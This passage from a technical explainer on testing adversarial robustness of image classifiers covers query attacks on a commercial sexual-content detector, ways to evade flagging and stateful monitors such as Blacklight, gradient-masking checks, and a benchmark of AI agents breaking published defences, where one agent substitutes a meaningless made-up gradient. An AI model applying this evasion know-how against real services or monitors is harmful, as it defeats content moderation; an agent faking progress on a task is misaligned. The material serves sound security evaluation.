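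They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 images. To reach a median change of 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The modified attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The 32/255 budget was four times the usual 8/255 and the changes were noticeable, although the images still showed what the detector was meant to catch. The attack was difficult partly because real services accept only whole-number pixel values, so an attacker can't measure an improvement smaller than 1/255. Attacks in the laboratory often rely on much finer adjustments.

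Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that, under this rule, an attack that triggers 79 flags would need 12 accounts, compared with 25 for the original attack. The detector they queried had no such rule, so they did not test this on a platform that restricts accounts. The estimate is for a median image, and half of the images would need more accounts.

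Secrecy therefore makes direct attacks harder, and much harder when the service flags failed attempts. Transfer attacks avoid most of this difficulty because the attacker crafts the image without contacting the service, but a finished example that fails may still be flagged.

### Monitors that look for similar queries

A service can also look for attacks by comparing queries. Consecutive attack queries tend to be close together, because the attacker takes small steps and samples points near the current image. The monitor described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) stores recent queries and raises an alarm when too many are alike. Watching each account separately is not enough, since an attacker can spread queries over several accounts.

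*Blacklight* (2020) relies on the same similarity but compares each query with a database shared by all accounts. To make the comparison fast, it stores short fingerprints of pieces of each image. It raises an alarm when enough fingerprints match.

Blacklight works very well against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and six standard attacks, including HopSkipJump, NES and Square, all had a success rate of 0%. The paper then adapted the attacks so that they used Blacklight's reactions to determine how different consecutive queries had to be to avoid detection. Success rates rose to between 83% and 99%, with 86% for HopSkipJump and 99% for the Boundary Attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports evading Blacklight by adding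 random noise to a label-only attack's search direction so that fewer fingerprints match.

A defender can respond by treating less similar images as suspicious, but honest users also send similar images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper, describes this trade-off between detection and false alarms as fundamental to such monitors. Newer designs therefore look for other signs of an attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) analyse how queries change from one to the next as well as how similar they are, and try to recognise an adversarial example while the attacker is still building it. An attacker who adds noise to hide the similarity may still leave a pattern in these changes.

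Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, detect attacks using the model's probabilities, which the service always has, even if it shows customers only labels. Their monitor first collects similar queries and then tests whether the probability of the original class follows a pattern over time. An attack should produce such a pattern because each query depends on earlier answers. Frames from a security camera may be just as similar to each other without producing one.

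They mixed 20 attack sequences with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills, and averaged the results over five attacks:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, so it would probably raise fewer on an ordinary service. The new monitor's false-alarm rate averaged 6% and was 9% with one of the attacks. At 6%, a service with a million honest queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day.

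The camera stills are also an easier test than live video, because the researchers shuffled them, which removed any gradual change. In a separate test with stills in their original order, the monitor again raised no false alarms. But fading daylight could plausibly produce a steady trend in a model's probabilities, which might look like an attack.

Lee and colleagues report that the adaptive method that had defeated Blacklight needed so much extra noise to avoid their monitor that it no longer produced adversarial examples. This is encouraging, but the monitor's own developers ran the test, and they used an attack designed to evade similarity checks. An attacker who knows that the monitor looks for patterns over time could try to disrupt them, perhaps by sending queries out of order when they don't depend on each other's answers.

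The two ways of catching attackers can reinforce each other. An attacker who avoids flags by approaching the boundary in small steps sends many more near-identical images, which gives a similarity monitor more matches to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test such monitors, so it is unknown how hard it is to evade both kinds of detection at once.

Monitors of this kind can do little against an attack that makes very few queries. Lee and colleagues' monitor needs at least 15 similar queries before it tests for a pattern, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The surrogate-based attack on Google Cloud Vision needed 2.9 queries per image.

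## Testing a robustness claim when gradients may be hidden

Blacklight stopped six standard attacks completely but failed against adapted versions of them. A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack was poorly suited to it. Mistaking the second for the first is common. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) lists four ImageNet defences with reported accuracies of between 75% and 86% under attack, which fell to 0% when other researchers tested them.

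Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist for avoiding the errors behind such failures in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences, such as PGD training, do not pass them all.

### The attacker's access and budgets

A robustness claim first needs a description of the attacker. Serban and colleagues ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, including any limit on queries and what the model returns to each query. They also count any input processing as part of the system under attack, so a tester has to submit images to the whole defence, not just the classifier inside it.

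Without these details, nobody can refute the claim. Suppose a developer reports 70% robust accuracy "against black-box attacks", and a tester reduces it to 20% with 50,000 queries per image. The developer can reply that the claim was about 1,000 queries. The tester also has to stay within the limits the claim states. If a defence claims robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues don't count an adversarial example at a larger distance as a break.

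They also require that the attacker know how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows a defender to keep a key secret but not the method. The secret has to be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it with queries. Fresh random noise for every query meets these conditions, but an attacker can extract a fixed random vector added to every output by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

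By this standard, a model's weights are a poor secret. Replacing them means training a new model, and adversarial examples for the old one may well transfer to it. An attacker can also learn a good deal about the model by querying it and training a substitute on its outputs. The 2019 guidance therefore covers only white-box evaluation. Robustness against an attacker with the weights implies robustness against one without them, but not the other way round.

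### Results that shouldn't occur

Certain results show that at least one attack isn't working properly:

- An attack with many steps does worse than one with a single step, although it could have stopped after the first.
- A larger perturbation budget makes an attack less successful, although every change that the smaller budget allowed is still available.
- Some images survive an unlimited budget, although the attacker could simply replace the image with one of another class.
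- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack.

The two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100 fails the third test, because PGD never moves from the cat image and so the attack fails at any budget. This test requires no knowledge of the defence. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

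Gomes applied these tests to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255 except where the table gives another, and the last row is a published network with strong adversarial training:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
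| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 68.0% | 65.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |

Adversarial Interpolation fails the test with an unlimited budget, because the network still classifies 4% of the images correctly. Feature Scatter passes, but doubling the budget lowers its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 28 for the adversarially trained network. If PGD were finding most of the adversarial examples, it should find many more when the budget doubles.

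The clearest case is the network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% as the attack budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255.

Gomes proposes another sign of masking, a large gap between a one-step attack and a stronger one. This sign is less reliable, because the ordinary network, which has no defence, shows a gap of 43 points between FGSM and AutoAttack, larger than the gap for Feature Scatter. A large gap is a good reason to ignore the FGSM result, but it doesn't show that a defence caused the gap.

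Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update during training, passes the other tests. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM, a larger perturbation budget lowers it further, an unlimited budget reduces it to zero, and the white-box attack is much more effective than SPSA. Yet the 11.5% accuracy measured under PGD overstated the model's robustness, since AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero.

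### What a black-box comparison can prove

When a black-box attack succeeds on an image where a white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of gradient masking if it happens across a dataset. They also advise looking at individual images, because an average can hide a group on which only the black-box attack works.

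Besides masking, the cause may be that the white-box attack had too few steps, a bad step size or a programming error. A tester should rule these out before blaming the defence, but whatever the cause, the white-box result was not the worst case.

If a black-box attack does no better than a white-box attack, that doesn't show the defence is robust, because both attacks may be weak, possibly for the same reason. On Feature Scatter, PGD left 67.5% accuracy and SPSA left 67.0%, although the two methods get their gradients in different ways. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%. SPSA overestimated the robustness of the logit-squeezing network by even more.

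Randomness, like a jagged loss, can make both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks failed.

### Putting a number on masking

Designing a strong attack takes time, and a tester who fails to find one still doesn't know whether one exists. Gomes therefore looked for an easily computed measure that could be used to detect gradient masking, as validation accuracy is used to detect overfitting.

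One possible sign of gradient masking is an input gradient that is large on average, as measured by E‖∇ₓL‖₂. Gomes expected masked networks to have larger gradients because their loss often changes sharply near the image. The one-step-trained Inception v3 did, but distillation shrinks the gradient, so a tester relying on this sign would have missed the masking in a distilled network.

Another candidate is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the direction of the worst change within the budget. In the one-pixel example with the ripple, the two point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. For a real network, nobody knows the worst change, so PGD's final perturbation has to stand in for it. On a network like Feature Scatter's, where PGD misses many adversarial examples, the gradient could agree with PGD while both point the wrong way.

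Gomes reports that some of the proposed metrics successfully measure how much different networks mask their gradients. These metrics seem useful for choosing which networks to examine more closely. But a good score can't replace an attack, because it doesn't rule out an adversarial example near an image.

### Transfer from several models

The next test is the transfer test that Carlini and Wagner recommended, which doesn't use the defended model's gradient. The tester generates high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and tries them on the defended one. The undefended model can have the same architecture and training data as the defended model.

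Carlini and colleagues recommend making the source model as similar to the target as possible. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained source and crafting examples that fool several sources at once. A later comparison by Fenaux and colleagues supports using other sources besides the closest match, since undefended sources alone understated the damage to defended models.

If the transferred examples fool the target more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack has missed inputs that fool the target. A lower success rate may only mean that the source models are a poor match for the target.

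### Running query attacks for long enough

Carlini and colleagues ask for at least one score-based attack and one label-only attack. A defence can disable a score-based attack by accident, for example by rounding its outputs so that small changes disappear. A label-only attack needs many more queries, but a defence has fewer ways to block it.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" suggests checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. With a maximum perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Stopping HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries, for instance, would have made the distilled MNIST network look more robust than it was.

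Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which a white-box attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, since these happen on the attacker's own computer. A limit on black-box queries can be realistic, but a developer who relies on one should still publish the attack's success rate at several query counts, so that readers with a different limit can use the results.

The doubling test can also mislead. Against linear AAA, the Square attack gained almost nothing after its first 100 queries, so a tester who kept doubling would have concluded that it had converged. It had stopped improving only because it was stuck, and a search that can reverse direction does far more damage to the same defence.

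Random search takes little effort and can catch gross errors in an evaluation. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. Random search is a very weak attack in thousands of dimensions, so if it finds adversarial examples that the other attacks missed, those attacks need fixing.

### An attack for this defence

Existing attacks come with settings that suited earlier models, so Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation that uses only these attacks to be of very limited value. They ask the developer to make a serious effort to break the defence. They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know a defence is present.

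*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* documents this kind of testing for thirteen defences. The researchers first read each defence's paper and looked for reasons the model might still be vulnerable despite the published tests. They then studied the source code for further ideas, built attacks based on what they found, and described their steps in the order they took them. They wanted to find out whether the original evaluation was adequate, and explicitly left open whether some versions of the defence techniques might improve robustness.

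The choice of attack depends on the suspected weakness. If the softmax saturates, the tester can use the logits. If the defence rounds its input, a smooth substitute for the rounding or a wider step may work. If it falsifies scores, the tester can try to recover the true ones. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random draw to a single value. The attack should then succeed easily. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and adding the randomness back would only hide the fault. Once it works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and measure how the success rate changes.

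### Testing the attacks themselves

Testers should also run every attack, with the same budgets, on an otherwise identical model without the defence. Suppose the Square attack fools the defended model on 24% of inputs. If it fools the undefended model on 95%, the defence has greatly reduced the attack's success. If it fools the undefended model on only 30%, the attack was too weak to be much of a test. Simulated annealing, which produced the reported worst case for Dashed Line Defense, was similarly weak against the undefended model.

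A defence often includes changes that are not meant to provide security, such as an extra layer that compensates for a side effect. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a second comparison model that keeps these changes and lacks only the parts meant to provide security. If this model also looks robust, the incidental changes are probably obstructing the attack. A newly designed attack also needs testing on defences already known to be broken or on a model that the tester has deliberately made vulnerable.

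### Similar success rates in a malware detector

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) compares attacks to show that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The defence protects a malware detector that classifies Windows programs using 2,381 numerical features. It runs the detector ten times with random dropout and measures how much the outputs vary. The more they vary, the more weight it gives to a second classifier that uses raw features of the file, and the more coarsely it rounds the input. The random dropout and the rounding can each make gradients unreliable.

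Five gradient attacks succeeded on 68.4% to 74.8% of programs without the defence and on 31.2% to 37.2% with it. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi then ran three more attacks on the defended detector:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 24.3% | 2,847 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 1,923 | 3,000 |
| BPDA, averaged over random draws | 31.5% | 38 | 50 |

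They conclude that the consistent results indicate genuine robustness rather than gradient masking. The black-box attacks did somewhat worse than the gradient attacks, so one sign of masking is absent. That is all the comparison can establish. (The BPDA attack isn't a black-box attack either, since it uses the detector's weights.)

There are several reasons to suspect the attacks were weak. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi give no results for Square or HopSkipJump on the undefended detector, so we can't tell how much of the attacks' failure is due to the defence. HopSkipJump works poorly when answers change at random, and they describe averaging over the random draws only for the BPDA attack. Fifty queries are also very few for an attack that must overcome both randomness and rounding.

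Even the gradient attacks left more than a quarter of programs correctly classified when there was no defence. One of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack, succeeded 72.6% of the time. In its original form, this attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation and should succeed almost every time. The lower rate might be due to a limit on the perturbation or to poor tuning of the attack.

Their other safeguards against masking don't rule it out. One checks that the variance of the gradient stays below a threshold, but a gradient that is zero everywhere would pass. They also suggest that the defence does well against Carlini and Wagner's attack because the rounding disrupts the gradient, which is masking.

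The detector may still be more robust than before. To support that claim, the developers would need to run the black-box attacks on the undefended detector and show that the attacks succeed for most programs within the same budgets. Against the defended detector, they should repeat queries to average out the dropout, raise the query limits at least tenfold, and give BPDA hundreds of steps. They should also test it on adversarial examples transferred from the undefended detector. If success rates against the defended detector stayed near 30% in all these tests, the case for real robustness would be fairly good.

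### Counting the inputs that survive every attack

Similar success rates hide another problem, because different attacks may fool different inputs. Here is a constructed example with ten inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it:

| Attack | Inputs fooled | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |

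An attacker can try all three attacks on each input and use whichever works. Only inputs 9 and 10 survive all three, so robust accuracy is 20%, although the lowest accuracy under any single attack is 60%.

Let s(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The two ways of counting are

worst case per input: (1/N) · Σₓ minₐ s(a, x) = 20%
worst single attack: minₐ (1/N) · Σₓ s(a, x) = 60%

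where N is the number of inputs. The first can never be higher than the second. If all three attacks had fooled the same four inputs, both would be 60%. With twelve successes spread over ten inputs, the first could also have been zero.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input figure, although they note that the single strongest attack often comes close to it. The difference matters most when several attacks are about equally successful, as with the malware detector. If the last three attacks there used the same programs and the same limit on changes, between 31.5% and 74.5% of the programs evaded the detector under at least one attack. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report an average success rate of 24.8%, which is below that range.

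An attacker who runs three query attacks with 5,000 queries each uses 15,000 queries on each input. The share of inputs that survive all three attacks is the robust accuracy at 15,000 queries, so a developer who claims robustness at 5,000 has to divide those 5,000 queries among the attacks. Attacks that run on the attacker's own computer don't add to the total.

### AutoAttack and its one black-box component

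AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all the attacks in the set. Because the attacks come with fixed settings, two groups that test the same model should get nearly the same result, and a developer can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

AutoAttack's only black-box component is the Square attack. Square can expose defences, such as input rounding, that make the gradient useless but whose scores still fall as an image approaches the decision boundary. It is much less useful when the scores are misleading, as they are with AAA. AutoAttack has no label-only attack, which could catch this, and no transfer attack.

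The overall score also doesn't show which component succeeded. The gradient-clipped network's accuracy was 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD could have caused that drop without Square. Readers need the result for each component to tell whether masking was responsible for the difference.

AutoAttack works best as a minimum requirement, because the fixed settings that make its results comparable also prevent it from adapting to a new defence. On the multi-resolution ensemble, the corrected adaptive attack removed most of the accuracy that remained under AutoAttack.

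### AI agents that attack published defences

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. If a program could design adaptive attacks, researchers could test every new defence against them before publication.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI agents are to doing this. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and try again. It is given the code of a defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it.

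The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, is based on a search of over 600,000 papers, which found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, which left 46 papers and 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a course on evaluating robustness, with code written to be easy to read. Each attack gets 1,000 images and the usual L∞ budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images.

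These are the shares of defences that the agents broke, according to the later version, which appeared in July 2025:

| Agent | Course exercises | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was only slightly better than the older model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many defences in their published form. More capable models have appeared since, so agents' success rates are probably higher now.

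Masked gradients were a major obstacle in the first version. The agents had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. The best agent at the time completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but gave the attack no useful direction. When the gradient existed but led away from the adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix.

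An agent can sometimes avoid this work. The first version acknowledges that gradient-free search alone breaks many defences, even though the benchmark is meant to test white-box attacks. An agent stuck at the second stage could still run the Square attack.

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because software problems often cause the failure. No model successfully attacked any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

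Under the success criterion, a defence that falls from 90% accuracy to 46% counts as unbroken, even if its developers had claimed 80%. The PGD-trained network in Gomes's tests would count as broken, although it shows no sign of masking, because AutoAttack left it with less than half of its original accuracy. A developer who used such an agent should look at the accuracy left after the attack rather than at whether the attack passes the threshold.

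*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents built on newer models discovered language-model attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, and describes this as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

### When a black-box claim is enough

Some developers only want to stop attackers who will never see the weights, which is a legitimate aim if the model stays on their servers and attackers can only query it. Carlini and colleagues accept that a paper about protecting a spam detector from such an attacker needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car. The evaluation still assumes that the attacker knows the method, including its settings.

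The aim is not legitimate for a model that customers download or that ships inside a device, because the attacker can read the weights. Meeting it also can't support a general claim that a training method makes networks more robust. Serban and colleagues add that a well-defined attacker may bear little resemblance to the attackers a system faces. Whether a limit of 10,000 queries is realistic depends on the service, its prices and how it handles suspicious accounts.

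The wording should keep the limits attached to the result. A constructed example of a claim that someone could check:

"We tested score-based, label-only and transfer attacks, each adapted to the defence, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker knows the defence and its settings but not the weights, sees the model's output probabilities, and may change each colour value by at most 8/255. For 22% of the images, at least one attack fooled the model within a total of 10,000 queries per image. The same attacks fooled an otherwise identical model without the defence on 99% of the images. We make no claim about attackers who have the weights."

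The claim "our defence is robust to black-box attacks" omits the details a tester would need to refute it. Readers may also assume that fewer adversarial examples exist, when the defence may only have made them harder to find. A developer whose defence alters scores could say that it reduces the success of score-based attacks at a given number of queries, and should report the result for label-only attacks alongside that claim.

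Independent testing is harder when a robustness claim depends on keeping the model's weights secret. Carlini and colleagues want developers to release their code and trained models, but publishing the weights would end that secrecy. A developer could instead release a second model, trained the same way on the same data, and keep the deployed one private. Testers could then design attacks with full access to the public model and measure how many of the resulting examples also fool the private one.
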